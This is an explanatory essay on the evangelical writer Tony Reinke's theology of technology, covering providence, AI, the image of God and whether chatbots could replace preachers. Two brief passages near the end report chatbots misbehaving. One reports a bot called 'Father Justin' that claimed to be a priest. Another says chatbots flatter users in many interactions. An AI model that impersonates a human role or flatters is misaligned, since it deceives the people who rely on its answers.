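# Tony Reinke on artificial intelligence, human uniqueness and the image of God

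## Who is Tony Reinke, and how does he think God relates to technology?

Tony Reinke (born 1977) is an American evangelical writer on Christian ethics and technology. He is a senior teacher at Desiring God, a ministry founded by the pastor John Piper, and he produces and hosts its podcast *Ask Pastor John*, on which Piper answers questions about theology and ethics. Reinke belongs to the Reformed tradition, the branch of Protestantism that goes back to John Calvin and strongly emphasizes God's providence, meaning his continuous government of everything that happens. Reinke holds that this providence extends to laboratories, factories and artificial intelligence (AI), so Christians have no reason to think that technology has escaped God's control.

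Reinke started out as a sports journalist and turned to Christian ethics after a conversion in early adulthood, as Plasterer (2024) reports in *Technology in the Light of Providence*. He comes from a family of inventors. In *God, Technology, and the Christian Life* (2022), he recalls that his grandfather and five great-uncles together held about three dozen patents, and that the family name still appears on irrigation machines across Nebraska. Before that book he wrote *12 Ways Your Phone Is Changing You* (2017), on smartphones, and *Competing Spectacles* (2019), on media and attention. In *Is Technology Holy or Worldly?*, a podcast episode for the launch of the 2022 book, Reinke explains that the phone book was harder to write than he expected because he could find no theology of technology to base it on. He wrote a ten-page outline of one as a stopgap and later expanded it into the 2022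 book. A German edition came out in 2025 with AI in its title, *Von Arche, Babel und KI* ("Of Ark, Babel and AI").

### Technology as amplified power

Reinke's short definition of technology is "applied science and amplified power". In *We're Thinking about Technology All Wrong*, a January 2022 podcast episode from his publisher, Crossway, he defined it more fully as making and using a technique to amplify the powers people already have. Technology therefore requires someone who knows how to use a tool, as well as the tool itself.

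Reinke's standard illustration is the fight between David and Goliath in 1 Samuel 17. He considers both men technologists, and thinks Christians who read the story as a contest of faith against technology are mistaken. Goliath, the Philistine champion, has bronze armour and a huge spear, which suit close combat with several enemies. King Saul offers David armour and a sword, but David has never practised with them, and without the right technique they would not amplify his strength. He uses his sling instead, which concentrates the force of his arm into one stone and is the better weapon at that distance. Reinke adds that the story is about the victory of David's God, and that human invention is secondary.

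The definition is wide enough to cover everything on a list Augustine wrote in the fifth century in praise of human ingenuity, from navigation to sauces. It also makes AI look like a continuation of earlier technology. When Matt Tully, the host of the Crossway podcast, asked whether AI differs fundamentally from earlier inventions, Reinke answered "Not necessarily" and pointed to its predecessors.

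Reinke's own scheme gives reason to doubt that answer. He divides the history of machines into three stages: tools that channel the strength of people and animals, engines that a person steers, and systems that run without constant human input, such as a self-driving car with a supervisor at the wheel. "Amplified power" describes a sling or a family car well, but it fits a self-running system less well because the machine makes some of the decisions. Christ Over All's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an evangelical essay that draws on Reinke's book, separates AI from older tools on roughly this ground. It argues that older tools extend what people do, whereas AI can also imitate and even impersonate it.

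Reinke borrows the word "technium" from Kevin Kelly, a cofounder of *Wired* magazine, to describe all technologies as one connected, self-reinforcing system. Kelly compares the growth of this system to biological evolution. New machines combine the strengths of older ones, the useful combinations spread, and the network of roads, cables, servers and power stations develops so much feedback that it gains a little independence. Reinke is a creationist who rejects Darwin's theory for living things but accepts it as a metaphor for machines. He also agrees with Kelly that hardly anyone could now cleanly remove a single technology from the system.

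People tend to respond to the technium as either dystopians or utopians. The dystopians, many of them religious, see the Tower of Babel being rebuilt, and their logical next step is to join the Amish. The utopians look forward to a permanent merger of human and machine. Reinke rejects both positions. He calls himself a "tech optimist", but his optimism is about God, while most people who use the label are predicting that things will turn out well. He expects the story of human technology to end badly, a view he takes from the Book of Revelation, and he worries about selfish motives in Silicon Valley.

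### How God governs invention

In *The Impact of Technology on the Christian Life*, the text of an interview from November 2023, Reinke (2025) describes creation as a playground that God has stocked with materials and powers. He thinks many Christians instead treat it as a garden where they may look but not touch. A smartphone, for example, contains some sixty elements that people took out of the ground and refined. Reinke credits God with inventing electricity and Benjamin Franklin with showing what it was, because it was already in the lightning when Franklin raised his kite. He also credits God with know-how, since in Isaiah 28 God teaches the farmer how to plant and harvest. Collin Prather, a data scientist who reviewed Reinke's book in Christianity Today's *I Write Algorithms for a Living. God Doesn’t Want Me to Quit* (2023), likens the idea to a game of question and answer in which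 engineers ask God what is possible and he answers through the material world.

In Reinke's view, God also makes the inventors, and they need not be believers. His first text for this is Genesis 4, where Cain murders his brother Abel, yet God puts a mark on Cain to keep others from killing him. Cain's descendants include the founders of livestock breeding, music and metalworking, and Reinke concludes that God spared Cain for the sake of those industries. That motive is Reinke's inference, since Genesis gives no such reason for the mark.

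Reinke draws a stronger claim from Isaiah 54:16, where God declares that he has created both the smith who forges weapons and the "ravager" who destroys with them. In Crossway's *Innovation Exists by God's Design*, an extract from the book, Reinke points out that the Hebrew verb for "created", *bara*, has only God as its subject in the Old Testament, and that the verse uses it for both the smith and the ravager. He concludes that God created Elon Musk to be Elon Musk, whatever Musk's motives for working eighty hours a week, and that God populates Silicon Valley with its most powerful engineers. In the same passage, he holds each person accountable for his or her own decisions and sins.

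Reinke reconciles these claims through an old doctrine called concurrence. In a Reformation21 review that shares the book's title, *God, Technology, and the Christian Life*, Ty Clark quotes Reinke describing God as the primary but remote cause of every human action and the human being as the secondary but near cause. In this view, God directs good directly and evil indirectly, usually without overriding anyone's will. The Gospel Coalition's reviewer highlights Reinke's claim that God governs people by governing their appetites: sword makers want to make swords, and ravagers want to ravage.

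Reformed theologians use the term "common grace" for the good things that God gives to everyone, believers or not, such as skill and invention. On Reinke's reading, Calvin taught that the Holy Spirit who converts Christians also prompts scientific discovery among non-Christians. The Dutch theologian and prime minister Abraham Kuyper took up the idea during the burst of invention between 1863 and 1913, which brought electric light, cars, aeroplanes and radio. After two world wars and the atomic bomb, Protestant theologians began to speak of technology mainly as domination and destruction. Reinke wants to recover the older view, in which Christians give thanks for technology as well as warn about it. He told Crossway that this history is his "theory", and his chief example there is the novelist C. S. Lewis, who wrote powerfully about the abuse of science and, Reinke thinks, struggled to see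 anything in technology that glorified God. One novelist is weak evidence for a claim about a century of theology, though the shift in mood after Hiroshima is easy to believe.

### Why he thinks no invention can escape

Reinke's last step is to list nine ways in which God restricts what people can make, the most basic being the natural laws God wrote into creation. One of the twelve "myths" he sets out to refute is that humans can release technological powers beyond God's control. Clark quotes his answer to Christians who fear that engineers, like Tolkien's dwarves, will dig too deep and wake a monster. If God did not want people to find something, "he simply didn't code it into the pattern of his creation." Reinke thinks that whatever people do find, including atomic power, was there by design.

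Economics also restricts invention. In the 2023 interview, Reinke said that 95 percent of Silicon Valley start-ups fail within five years and that about 97 percent of American patents never earn a profit. He gave no source for either figure. Even if they are correct, they show only that few inventions make money, and a government or a very rich company can still build something that never does.

Reinke finds a cultural limit on technology in the story of Babel. In Genesis 11, the people of one city build a tower to the sky, and God confuses their language and scatters them. Reinke denies that God was hostile to building or to cities. He suggests that the builders used waterproof tar because they expected a second flood and meant to survive it without God. In his account, God turned one city into thousands by giving the people many languages, and cultures that speak differently also think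 differently about machines. He gave Crossway the example of facial recognition, which one society may welcome and another refuse as a tool of government coercion. He considers the arguments over COVID vaccines a healthy case of the same friction. This check is easy to observe, but it is hard to reconcile with the technium, which Kelly describes as a single system spanning the globe, because one country's refusal protects its neighbours less as more of the world comes to run on the same machines.

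Reinke thinks God may also step in directly. He asks how many catastrophes God has already stopped, in a sentence Halloran quotes in *God, Technology, and the Christian Life*, a blog post about the book. Nobody can count disasters that did not happen, so the remark will persuade only readers who already share his view of God.

Reinke applies the doctrine to language models in Desiring God's *Authentic Preaching in the Age of AI* (2025), a lecture at Phoenix Seminary. He rejects the view that AI is a Promethean power, like the fire Prometheus stole from the gods, which humans were never meant to hold and which could make them masters over God. He adds that he is no Luddite. He cites Proverbs 16:1, in which people make plans in the heart "but the answer of the tongue is from the Lord." Reinke extends the verse from tongues to outputs of every kind, including Google searches and chatbot replies,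 and concludes that God governs each one.

The conclusion that God governs chatbots follows from the general doctrine that he governs everything, but not from the proverb alone, which is about human speech. Reinke says God also governs the ravager, so the fact that God governs a chatbot's answer doesn't show that the answer is true or that God approves of it, and users still have to check it.

### The objection from terrible technologies

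In a Crossway interview, Tully asked Reinke why someone who fully accepts that God is sovereign should not worry about the future, given that God has allowed people to develop terrible technologies and use them for terrible evil. Reinke replied that God upholds creation at every moment and sets narrow limits on human inventiveness in nine ways, though that inventiveness feels unlimited. He later discussed the crucifixion, the most important example for a Christian. Roman soldiers used metalwork and a torture technique to kill Jesus, he said, which was the worst misuse of technology ever, and God turned it to good.

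This answers the charge that God has lost control, but the nine limits do little for the different worry that Tully's listener had, because people made crosses and atomic bombs within all nine. Nor can anyone use the limits to predict which weapon or machine God will rule out next, since the only evidence that he permits something is that somebody has built it. Reinke does not promise safety. "We will make mistakes and maim ourselves along the way," he writes near the end of the book, in a passage that Reformation21's reviewer quotes. According to Plasterer, Reinke has also argued that technology leaves people more exposed than before to dangers ranging from identity theft to nuclear annihilation. He offers confidence about the final outcome, but that confidence depends entirely on trusting God to bring it about.

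He thinks people with that confidence should still act. In a line that The Gospel Coalition quotes, he writes that no sparrow falls without God's will, but that a pile of dead sparrows under a wind turbine calls for an environmental inquiry.

### What reviewers made of the book

Christian reviewers mostly welcomed the book. Prather, who works for the robot maker iRobot, had grown disillusioned with his career when he read it. He wrote in Christianity Today that it gave him a firmer basis for judging his own habits and the ethical problems of his industry. Kenneth McMullen of Reformed Theological Seminary liked that Reinke asks how God relates to technology before asking how Christians should. But in his review, also titled *God, Technology, and the Christian Life*, McMullen doubted that ordinary churchgoers believe all twelve myths. He also thought that the long third chapter, on where technologies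 come from, slowed the book down, and that Reinke tried too hard to defend cities.

Clark, who works at a technology company and describes himself as a hopeful pessimist, raised a deeper objection in Reformation21. He complained that Reinke treats every technology as inevitable, like a natural resource that someone is bound to find. Without more care, Clark argued, human sin begins to look inevitable too. Reinke could answer that concurrence keeps people responsible for what they do, and Clark himself accepts that God governs every human action. Clark's sharper point is that if the only moral question is how people use a technology, its users bear all the responsibility and its developers none. He took Reinke to believe that nobody can develop a technology that is evil in itself.

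The reviewers' accounts of Reinke seem at first to conflict. McMullen praised him for denying that technology is neutral and quoted him as saying that each technology has "certain biases and tendencies". Clark quoted him as saying that the real ethical challenge lies in how people wield new possibilities, not in which ones they should create. Both quotations come from page 70. Reinke recognises that tools push their users in certain directions, but, judging by these passages, he does not conclude that an engineer should sometimes leave a tool unbuilt. That is a serious gap for anyone who builds AI. His test of whether a Christian can thank God for an innovation in good conscience might help to fill it, since an engineer could apply it before starting work, just as a customer could before buying.

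Clark also thought the book lacked any real treatment of side effects. Air conditioning, for example, drew people off their porches and changed life in whole cities, though nobody had misused it. Marshall McLuhan and Ivan Illich, the critics who studied such effects, do not appear in the book, and Jacques Ellul appears mainly as a pessimist. Clark recommended the Amish practice of letting one member try a device and report back before the community decides. He noted that Reinke had paid attention to these matters in his book on phones.

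### The image of God

Reinke does not fear that machines will overthrow God because he believes in providence. Whether machines could replace people is a separate question, which for Christians depends on the image of God (in Latin, *imago Dei*), the teaching from Genesis 1 that God made only human beings in his likeness. Genesis does not specify what this likeness consists of. Dorobantu (2022), in *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the common answers into three groups.

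- The substantive reading makes the image a capacity that only humans have, usually reason. It probably owes much to Aristotle's idea of man as the rational animal. Dorobantu finds few defenders of it today, because scientists have found most of the supposedly unique capacities, at least in part, in other animals.
- The functional reading makes the image a role. In the ancient Near East a king was the "image" of a god because he ruled on the god's behalf, and in the same way God appoints humans to rule and care for the earth.
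- The relational reading places the image in the bond that humans have with God and with one another, which reflects the relationships within the Trinity.

AI challenges more than the first of these readings. Dorobantu observes that if machines came to manage the earth better than people do, they might seem to have the better claim to that role. He thinks the functional and relational readings can still hold, as long as they are based on spiritual priesthood, authentic personal relationships and vulnerability instead of intellectual power.

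Evangelicals often combine the readings. The Christ Over All essay says that God made humans to represent his rule and righteous character, which is a role, but it also denies that AI will ever have a rational soul or a conscience, which are capacities. Reinke himself emphasizes the body. In the 2023 interview he rejected the idea that a person is basically a consciousness. He traces that idea to transhumanism, the project of overcoming the body's limits with technology. He argued that birth, baptism, the Lord's Supper and the resurrection of the dead all involve a body, and that God gave people bodies that help define who they are.

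## Can a machine rival a human person?

Reinke has given three main reasons for thinking that no machine can rival a human person. In 2022 he dismissed conscious computers as science fiction. In 2023 he argued that a person is a body and a soul, and therefore more than a mind. In 2025 he argued that engineers' failures to copy human intelligence show how unusual it is. The 2023 argument has held up best because it does not depend on how capable machines become. The other two assume that machines fall short of people, which has become harder to defend.

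### Pattern-finding and the singularity

In his January 2022 interview with Crossway, Reinke said people use the term "artificial intelligence" in two senses. In the everyday sense, it means powerful computers that find patterns in huge amounts of data and act on them faster than any person could. His examples were self-driving cars, which steer by a constant stream of data from their sensors, and Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system. He thought this kind of AI was real, and important enough for China and America to race each other for computer chips.

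Reinke considered the other sense, the singularity, truer to the definition, but he called it science fiction. He described it as the moment when computers "collectively awaken into one unified, autonomous consciousness", with creativity their engineers did not put there. AI would then do every job, including hosting podcasts and answering the questions on them.

Few people define the singularity so narrowly. Fauria (2025) explains in *AI apocalypse?*, an Associated Press report, that people disagree about the word's meaning but broadly use it for a future point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and perhaps sets off rapid, irreversible change. Others mean runaway self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. Neither definition requires a computer to be conscious, so Reinke's dismissal does not address them.

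Reinke relied on *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) by Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, for the claim that nobody had made any real progress towards AI in the second sense, which was "at best a scientific unknown".

Larson's case rests on three kinds of inference. Deduction applies rules to reach conclusions that must follow, and AI researchers mostly relied on it until the 1980s, according to The Wire Science's review. Induction generalises from examples, as modern deep-learning systems do. Abduction guesses at an explanation for a puzzling fact, as when someone sees a wet street and supposes that it has rained. In the Independent Institute reviewer's summary, Larson argues that human-level intelligence requires abduction and that no one knows how to program it, so computers do not have human-level intelligence.

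That conclusion covers only computers at the time of writing. In Farsight's interview *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?*, Larson objected to the idea that the field is on an inevitable path to general AI. He recalled thinking in 2005 that human-level AI could not arrive within twenty years "without some major unexpected scientific breakthrough". He allowed for such a breakthrough, so "science fiction" is a stronger verdict than Reinke's source supports.

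The premise about programming also has a gap, because a system could learn abduction in training without anyone knowing how to program it, and there is good evidence that systems can. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, including the problem that the fewest contestants solved. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and it learned by attempting millions of practice problems. A finished proof is pure deduction, but finding one requires guessing which ideas might lead to it, and nobody programmed those guesses into AlphaProof.

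Reinke could still call proving Olympiad problems pattern-finding, but the term would then no longer distinguish what machines do from what clever people do.

Even Reinke's podcast example is now dated, because AI has learned to write podcast answers without becoming conscious. In his 2025 lecture at Phoenix Seminary, which Desiring God published, Reinke reported that John Piper had asked ChatGPT for an 800-word answer in Piper's own style. Piper thought that if he had read it on *Ask Pastor John*, neither Reinke nor the listeners would have noticed.

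Larson is still sceptical. In 2026 he published a successor to the book, *Augmented Human Intelligence*, and he writes in *After AI* (2026) that the hype hides a growing need for human intelligence. One of his remaining objections is the "grounding problem" of how the word "cup" comes to refer to the cup on the kitchen table. In *The Top 5 Misconceptions About AI Right Now* (2026), he argues that engineers have "mostly routed around" this problem without solving it. He may be right. A correct proof shows that a system can do mathematics, but not whether its words mean anything to it.

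Whether a machine is conscious is a separate question. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?*, published in the same month as Reinke's interview, Lumbreras (2022) points out that a machine could perform every human task and still have no inner experience. She compares AI to a cockatoo taught to say "I missed you". Nobody supposes that the bird means it, because a trainer supplied the sentence, whereas a child learns words and grammar and then uses them to express a feeling. Lumbreras therefore wants to know how a behaviour arose before she treats it as a sign of inner life. She thought the AI of 2022 could imitate an inner life without having one, but did not rule out that another technology might produce one.

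Reinke may well be right that no computer is conscious, but his 2022 argument gives little reason to believe it beyond the lack of progress at the time. Much of what he placed after the singularity, including the loss of jobs, depends only on what machines can do, not on whether they are conscious.

### A body and a soul

By November 2023 Reinke was more concerned with what the makers of computers believe about people than with what computers can do. He told the C.S. Lewis Institute that AI as a whole "is built from a transhumanistic worldview", which treats the body as baggage that falls ill, breaks and dies. He described where this leads, with people using AI to think faster, then connecting their brains to a computer, and finally hoping to move their consciousness out of the body and keep it in the cloud for ever.

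This last step is usually called mind uploading. It depends on what Lumbreras calls patternism, the belief that reality consists of information. If that is true, a perfect copy of the connections in someone's brain would also carry over their consciousness and identity.

Reinke answered that a person is soul and body together. He pointed to the sacraments, the resurrection and ordinary church life. He said that everything he does online is "my brain, my brain, my brain", and that he never comes across cognitively disabled Christians in his social media feed. He does see and hear them in his local church, where people meet face to face without an edit button.

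That example strengthens the argument. If someone with a severe cognitive disability is as fully a person as anyone else, then intelligence is not what makes a person, and a machine comes no closer to being one by growing more intelligent, even if it outdoes every living mathematician. Catholic teaching has moved in a similar direction. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* of May 2026, Pope Leo XIV criticises transhumanists for seeking "an enhanced and almost disembodied humanity". Amo Usanos and Farrugia (2026) quote this phrase in *Technology and Theology, as Artificial Intelligence Comes of Age*, their study of AI and the image of God.

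However, having a body is not enough to set humans apart from machines, because a robot has one too. Reformed churches also teach that the soul lives on between death and the resurrection, so a person can exist for a time without a body. Reinke's account of human uniqueness must therefore include the soul and God's promise to raise the dead, and only believers accept either. He has shown nonbelievers that mind uploading conflicts with Christianity, but not that it would fail.

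His history is also too sweeping. *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a review of Larson's book in The New Atlantis, identifies two ideas at the start of AI research: that machines could in principle reproduce every aspect of intelligence, and that they would inevitably do so in time. A researcher could accept both of these claims about intelligence and still believe that a person is much more than an intellect.

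Transhumanists have influence in the field. The computer scientist Ray Kurzweil told Fauria that AI will become embedded in people, and when she asked whether he considers AI his religion, he eventually said yes. Christopher Watkin, a Christian writer who teaches at Monash University in Melbourne, said on The Gospel Coalition's Gospelbound podcast in 2026 that some of AI's architects regard humanity as a transitional species. He cited Elon Musk's remark that humans are a "bootloader" (a small program that starts a bigger one) for artificial general intelligence. But Fauria found that ideas like Kurzweil's are far from universal in Silicon Valley. The physicist Max Tegmark told her that the scientific case for them is no stronger than the case for a religious afterlife.

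Even if Reinke were right about where AI came from, by his own reasoning that would not count against it. In the same interview, he said that God used Cain's rebellious descendants to found whole industries, and he rejected the idea that Christians can trust a technology only if a Christian made it. So Christians may use chatbots despite AI's association with Kurzweil, just as they may use metal despite its association with Cain. Christianity Today's reviewer points out a similar lesson about materials in Reinke's book, which notes that Noah waterproofed the ark with tar and that the builders of Babel used tar in their tower a few generations later.

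Reinke made a better point when he warned that AI shapes how its users, if they are not careful, think about what a human being is. Someone who spends the day with a tool that rewards quick thinking may start to value people for quick thinking. That could happen whatever the tool's makers believed, even if they were devout Christians. Testing the claim would take evidence about users, which Reinke did not offer.

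### Learning by copying

In his 2025 lecture, Reinke took a more cheerful view of the attempt to build artificial minds. He began with the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow, who described "two cultures" through which people learn about themselves. Artists and philosophers reflect on human life, and scientists run experiments. Kevin Kelly has proposed a third, "maker culture", in which people study something by trying to build it. It has developed over the past fifty years. Reinke's examples include artificial life, simulated societies, and two-legged robots whose makers learn how bones, joints and muscles work together in walking.

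He applied the same idea to the mind, arguing that failed attempts to copy human intelligence "illuminate the true complexity and uniqueness of human intelligence". He also thought that every attempt at AI brings a deeper understanding of human intelligence than decades of traditional neurobiology, but he offered no evidence for this.

Reinke combines two claims here. The first, that people learn about a thing by building a copy, is sound, and it holds even when the copy works. A robot that walks well teaches its makers at least as much about walking as one that falls over. The second claim, that human intelligence is unique, depends on machines failing to copy it. Each time a machine masters some part of intelligence, that part is no longer unique to humans, and the argument gets weaker. A chess program that beats the world champion has taught people something about chess, but it has also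 shown that machines can master the game.

The body-and-soul argument doesn't have this weakness, because even if a machine matched every human intellectual ability, Reinke could still say that it had no soul, no baptism and no resurrection to look forward to. His position in 2025 would have been stronger if he had returned to this argument.

Reinke uses maker culture differently elsewhere in the same lecture, where a machine's success would help his argument. He imagines a hologram of the Victorian preacher Charles Spurgeon that delivers sermons as good as the real ones, and says the technology for it already exists. Because such a machine could supply the words, he argues, Christians have to say what else preaching involves. This is a good use of the idea, because a convincing copy forces people to define the original more carefully, as Reinke tries to do with his eight marks of authentic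 preaching.

### The "humanity of the gaps"

Defining people by what machines cannot do has its own risk, because the definition then has to change as machines improve. In an essay adapted from the book *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), a writer for The Gospel Coalition calls this the "humanity of the gaps". The name alludes to the "God of the gaps" of the nineteenth century, when some theologians looked for God in whatever science could not yet explain. As science advanced, the gaps closed and faith looked like a retreat into ignorance. The essayist thinks people now treat humanity the same way. They said AI would never be creative, translate an idiom or win at Go, and each time they had to find a new essence of humanity.

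The objection applies fully to Reinke's 2025 argument, because he looked for human uniqueness in what machines fail to do well. It applies partly to his 2022 argument, because he assumed that machines would lack real creativity until they became conscious.

The essay, too, bases human uniqueness partly on what machines lack, although it offers the whole biblical story, from creation to redemption, as an alternative. Language models cannot suffer or repent, and nobody can punish them, because they have no interests to lose. These are better markers of human uniqueness than playing Go because they concern experience and responsibility, but a future machine with interests of its own would put them in doubt.

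Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, expects AI to undermine the Christian view. He told Fauria that religion will be in trouble if people create beings that think and act for themselves, perhaps with robot bodies, and that people may then realise they are less special than they thought. He said the belief that God made people in his image "may go out the window."

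Hinton predicts what people will believe, and he may be right about many of them, but he does not show that the doctrine is false. His remark assumes that the image of God consists in the ability to think and act independently, so that a machine with the same ability would share it. This is roughly the substantive reading, which treats the image as a capacity, and some evangelicals hold it. The Gospel Coalition's *AI Impressive Not Transcendent* lists consciousness, moral agency, creativity, rationality and love among the ways people reflect their Creator, and describes AI as *imago hominis*, made in the image of man. A Christian who bases human dignity on these qualities has reason to worry each time a machine appears to acquire one.

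Watkin gives the strongest reply to this kind of worry. He told The Gospel Coalition that if being human means having intelligence, agency or consciousness, then "AI is coming for you". He believes that being in God's image is a gift that depends on how God treats people, not on their abilities. Babies who cannot yet speak have it, as do people with dementia who have lost their words. On this view, no machine can earn the image by passing a test, because no human earned it that way. Nobody can check this claim by observation, so it will comfort Christians more than it will persuade Hinton.

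### How much Reinke says about the image of God

Reinke does not mention the image of God in any of these three arguments. He defends human uniqueness without explaining the doctrine Christians usually base it on, so matching him with one of the three standard readings requires inference.

Reinke's 2022 and 2025 arguments best fit the substantive reading because both rest on capacities, the first on consciousness and creativity and the second on intelligence. His 2023 argument is closer to the relational reading, which places the image in people's bonds with God and one another. Baptism, the Lord's Supper and the local church are all such bonds. His emphasis on the body does not belong to any one reading, though Amo Usanos and Farrugia also hold that people express reason and spirit through their bodies and relationships.

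In these arguments, Reinke does not connect invention with the functional reading of the image of God, in which humans represent God by ruling and caring for the earth. The connection would seem natural for him, since he has written a theology of invention. Pope Leo makes it in *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he calls innovation in some sense "a human form of participation in the divine act of creation". But using the functional reading would have brought problems. Lumbreras notes that theologians of disability object to it because it seems to give a lesser share of the image to people who cannot perform the role.

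Amo Usanos and Farrugia borrow a phrase from Dorobantu to warn that all three readings risk becoming "another kind of 'theology of the gaps'" if AI reaches human level. They turn to a fourth, eschatological reading, in which the image lies in the relationship with God that humans will have at the end of time. Reinke's appeal to the resurrection would fit this reading well, and what he says about disabled Christians in his church would fit Watkin's idea of the image as a gift. Either idea would give him a reason for human uniqueness that no advance in AI could remove, but he does not state either one in these arguments.

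## What does Reinke say AI can never do?

The broadest limit Reinke places on AI is that, like every other technology, it cannot save anyone. The fourth chapter of his 2022 book is titled "What Can Technology Never Accomplish?", and one of the book's nine main texts is Psalm 20, a prayer for a king going into battle. Its best-known verse contrasts people who trust in chariots and horses with people who trust in God. The king still has to fight, so the psalmist is warning him against trusting in his weapons, not against using them.

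In the November 2023 interview, Reinke applied the psalm to Americans with insulated homes, a strong military and a hospital five minutes away. People put their hope in such things, he said: "They won't let us down. Until they do." He added that the land God promised to Israel held iron and copper as well as milk and honey, and that the Israelites were to remember God once they had built an economy on those metals. Reinke moves quickly from relying on comforts to worshipping them, but a patient can expect a hospital to set a broken leg without treating it as a saviour. He also gives no evidence for his belief that most Americans feel they can do without God.

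In the book, Reinke calls the belief that invention will rescue humanity the "Gospel of Technology". In this gospel, he writes, "there is no fall of man, only impediments to the rise of man." In this view, the enemy is anything that restricts people's control over their bodies, productivity or lifespan, and innovation can defeat it. In Christianity, the problem is instead sin, and the rescuer is Christ. Christianity Today's reviewer counted the phrase "Gospel of Technology" among the book's greatest contributions because it names an unease about technology that Christians often fail to explain.

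*God, Technology, and the Christian Life by Tony Reinke*, a review in Servants of Grace, points out that the two gospels differ most sharply over death. Reinke calls death an enemy that medicine can numb or postpone but only Christ has defeated. He denies that it is a "technical glitch" awaiting a "technical solution". No advance in medicine could refute him, because doubling the human lifespan would only postpone death, and people who no longer aged would still, in his view, need God's forgiveness. But his argument gives unbelievers no reason to refuse a longer life.

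### What he grants to the machines

The claim that technology cannot save applies to all tools, not only AI. In his 2025 lecture at Phoenix Seminary, Reinke considers whether AI in particular could replace preachers. He begins by conceding a great deal.

Reinke told his audience that he had recently done his morning devotions in ChatGPT. He gave it his Bible reading plan, read the day's four passages in the chat, and asked for a 2,000-word devotional that drew them together into one application. In the text that Desiring God published, he says he was "consistently shocked" at how accurate, orthodox and helpful the results were. He explained that sound teaching has a pattern, as Paul writes in 2 Timothy 1:13, and that AI recognises patterns.

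Other tests of chatbots' orthodoxy gave mixed results. The Gospel Coalition had seven theologians grade seven popular models on seven common religious questions, and the Chinese model DeepSeek came far ahead of the rest. Russell Moore recounted in *Christianity Today* that in 2024 the apologetics group Catholic Answers demoted "Father Justin", a chatbot that had claimed to be a priest and said Gatorade could be used for baptism in an emergency. Newer models may well do better. Such errors do not weaken Reinke's argument, because he assumes that machines will get the doctrine right.

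Reinke develops the point by describing his Spurgeon hologram, the "Spurgeon AI Preaching Bot 2000", in detail. Its builders feed a model the preacher's 63 volumes of sermons and everything else he wrote, and add a British voice. A new church that meets in a school gymnasium could use it every Sunday. The elders would choose the Bible text, the length and the current events to mention, and then dim the lights. Reinke compares the exercise to flooring a car's accelerator to find out what the engine can do. He says people first discover what is possible and then scale back to what is helpful.

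For an episode of *Ask Pastor John* in February 2025, John Piper asked ChatGPT about the dangers of a pastor using AI. Five seconds later he had an answer in his own style, with an introduction, a conclusion and five points, most of which came with a Bible quotation. In Desiring God's transcript, Piper calls the essay "excellent, unbelievable" and says that passing it off as his own would have been "wicked".

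Piper's first objection was to deception. He told pastors to use ChatGPT for information and inspiration, but not for composition unless they give it credit. Giving credit would avoid the deception, but it would not answer his other objection, that AI cannot worship, because worship means feeling rightly about God as well as thinking rightly. According to RealClearReligion's *The Real Problem with AI Prayers*, he made the same point at a Gospel Coalition conference. He read out a prayer that ChatGPT had written from the theology of the biblical scholar Don Carson, and the crowd seemed impressed. Piper then told them it was not a prayer at all, because it came from a soulless machine.

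### Ezekiel's scroll and the eight marks

If a machine can supply the sermon, Reinke asks, why does a church need a preacher? He answers from Ezekiel 2:1–3:11, where God sends the prophet to the rebellious Israelites in exile. Ezekiel has fallen on his face before God's glory, and the Spirit sets him on his feet. A hand holds out a scroll with words of mourning and woe on both sides, and God tells him to eat it. It tastes as sweet as honey. God then explains the act by telling Ezekiel to receive all his words in his heart and speak them to the exiles. Reinke concludes that preachers must absorb God's message before they deliver it, and he draws eight marks of authentic preaching from the story:

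1. It requires a lifelong diet of Scripture, which seminary only begins.
2. It consumes the whole Bible, down to the laments and genealogies.
3. It requires personality. A preacher is less like a postman than a delegate who turns up in person.
4. It is applied, first of all to the preacher's own life.
5. It exemplifies the spiritual war for God's word, because the congregation watches someone fight to trust and obey it.
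6. It is relational. The preacher loves the people in the room.
7. It is affectionate. The preacher has come to delight in even the hard passages.
8. It is Spirit-empowered. The Holy Spirit guides what the preacher says.

Ezekiel, a prophet who received new revelation, is an unusual model for a pastor who explains an old text. Reinke replies in a note that ordinary preachers need even more diligence because they lack Ezekiel's direct call.

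All eight marks concern the preacher, so a machine would come no closer to meeting them by writing better sermons. Several could also describe a text, since a written sermon can range over the whole Bible, show personality, apply its passage to daily life and sound affectionate. A chatbot can write such a sermon. ChatGPT reproduced Piper's manner, and Reinke asked it for application every morning. But Reinke defines even these marks by what has happened to the speaker. Personality, for him, means that a particular person has absorbed the message, and application means that the text has already affected the preacher's life. The lifelong diet, the spiritual war, the love for a congregation and the help of the Spirit do not describe a text.

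This protects the argument from advances in AI, but it also means Reinke has not shown that a machine's sermon is worse to listen to. His marks also exclude some human preachers, which he accepts: "Saying orthodox things without conviction is not preaching." The biblical writers are sometimes more generous. Jonah resented the people of Nineveh, yet the city repented when he preached. In Philippians 1, Paul rejoices that Christ is preached, even by people who do it out of envy and rivalry. Reinke's marks work better as a description of what preachers should be than as a definition of preaching.

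Reinke's argument about spiritual war has a separate weakness, because his supporting example is about human preaching, not AI. He says Satan is "not worried about orthodox AI outputs" because he can snatch them away before they take root in anyone's heart. As support, Reinke cites a 1625 complaint by the Puritan William Harrison that people could listen to a preacher for an hour and walk away unable to recall a word.

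Reinke does criticise the words themselves in one place. He says AI is great at predicting what people want, whereas a preacher must also say what they would rather not hear. Chatbots do tend to flatter. In an essay for Mere Orthodoxy (2026), Andrew Noble, who serves at a church in Ontario, cites a figure of 58 percent of interactions. But the elders in charge of the Spurgeon bot could ask it for a sermon on judgement.

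### Sermon preparation and other creative work

In discussing the mark of application, Reinke estimates that about 30 percent of his own preparation time goes into understanding the text. The other 70 percent goes into digesting it, which includes feeling it, putting it into his own words, working out what it means for him and his audience, and finding illustrations. If his experience is typical, a chatbot that did all the research would save a preacher less than a third of the preparation time. A chatbot that wrote the draft would take over part of the work that forms the preacher.

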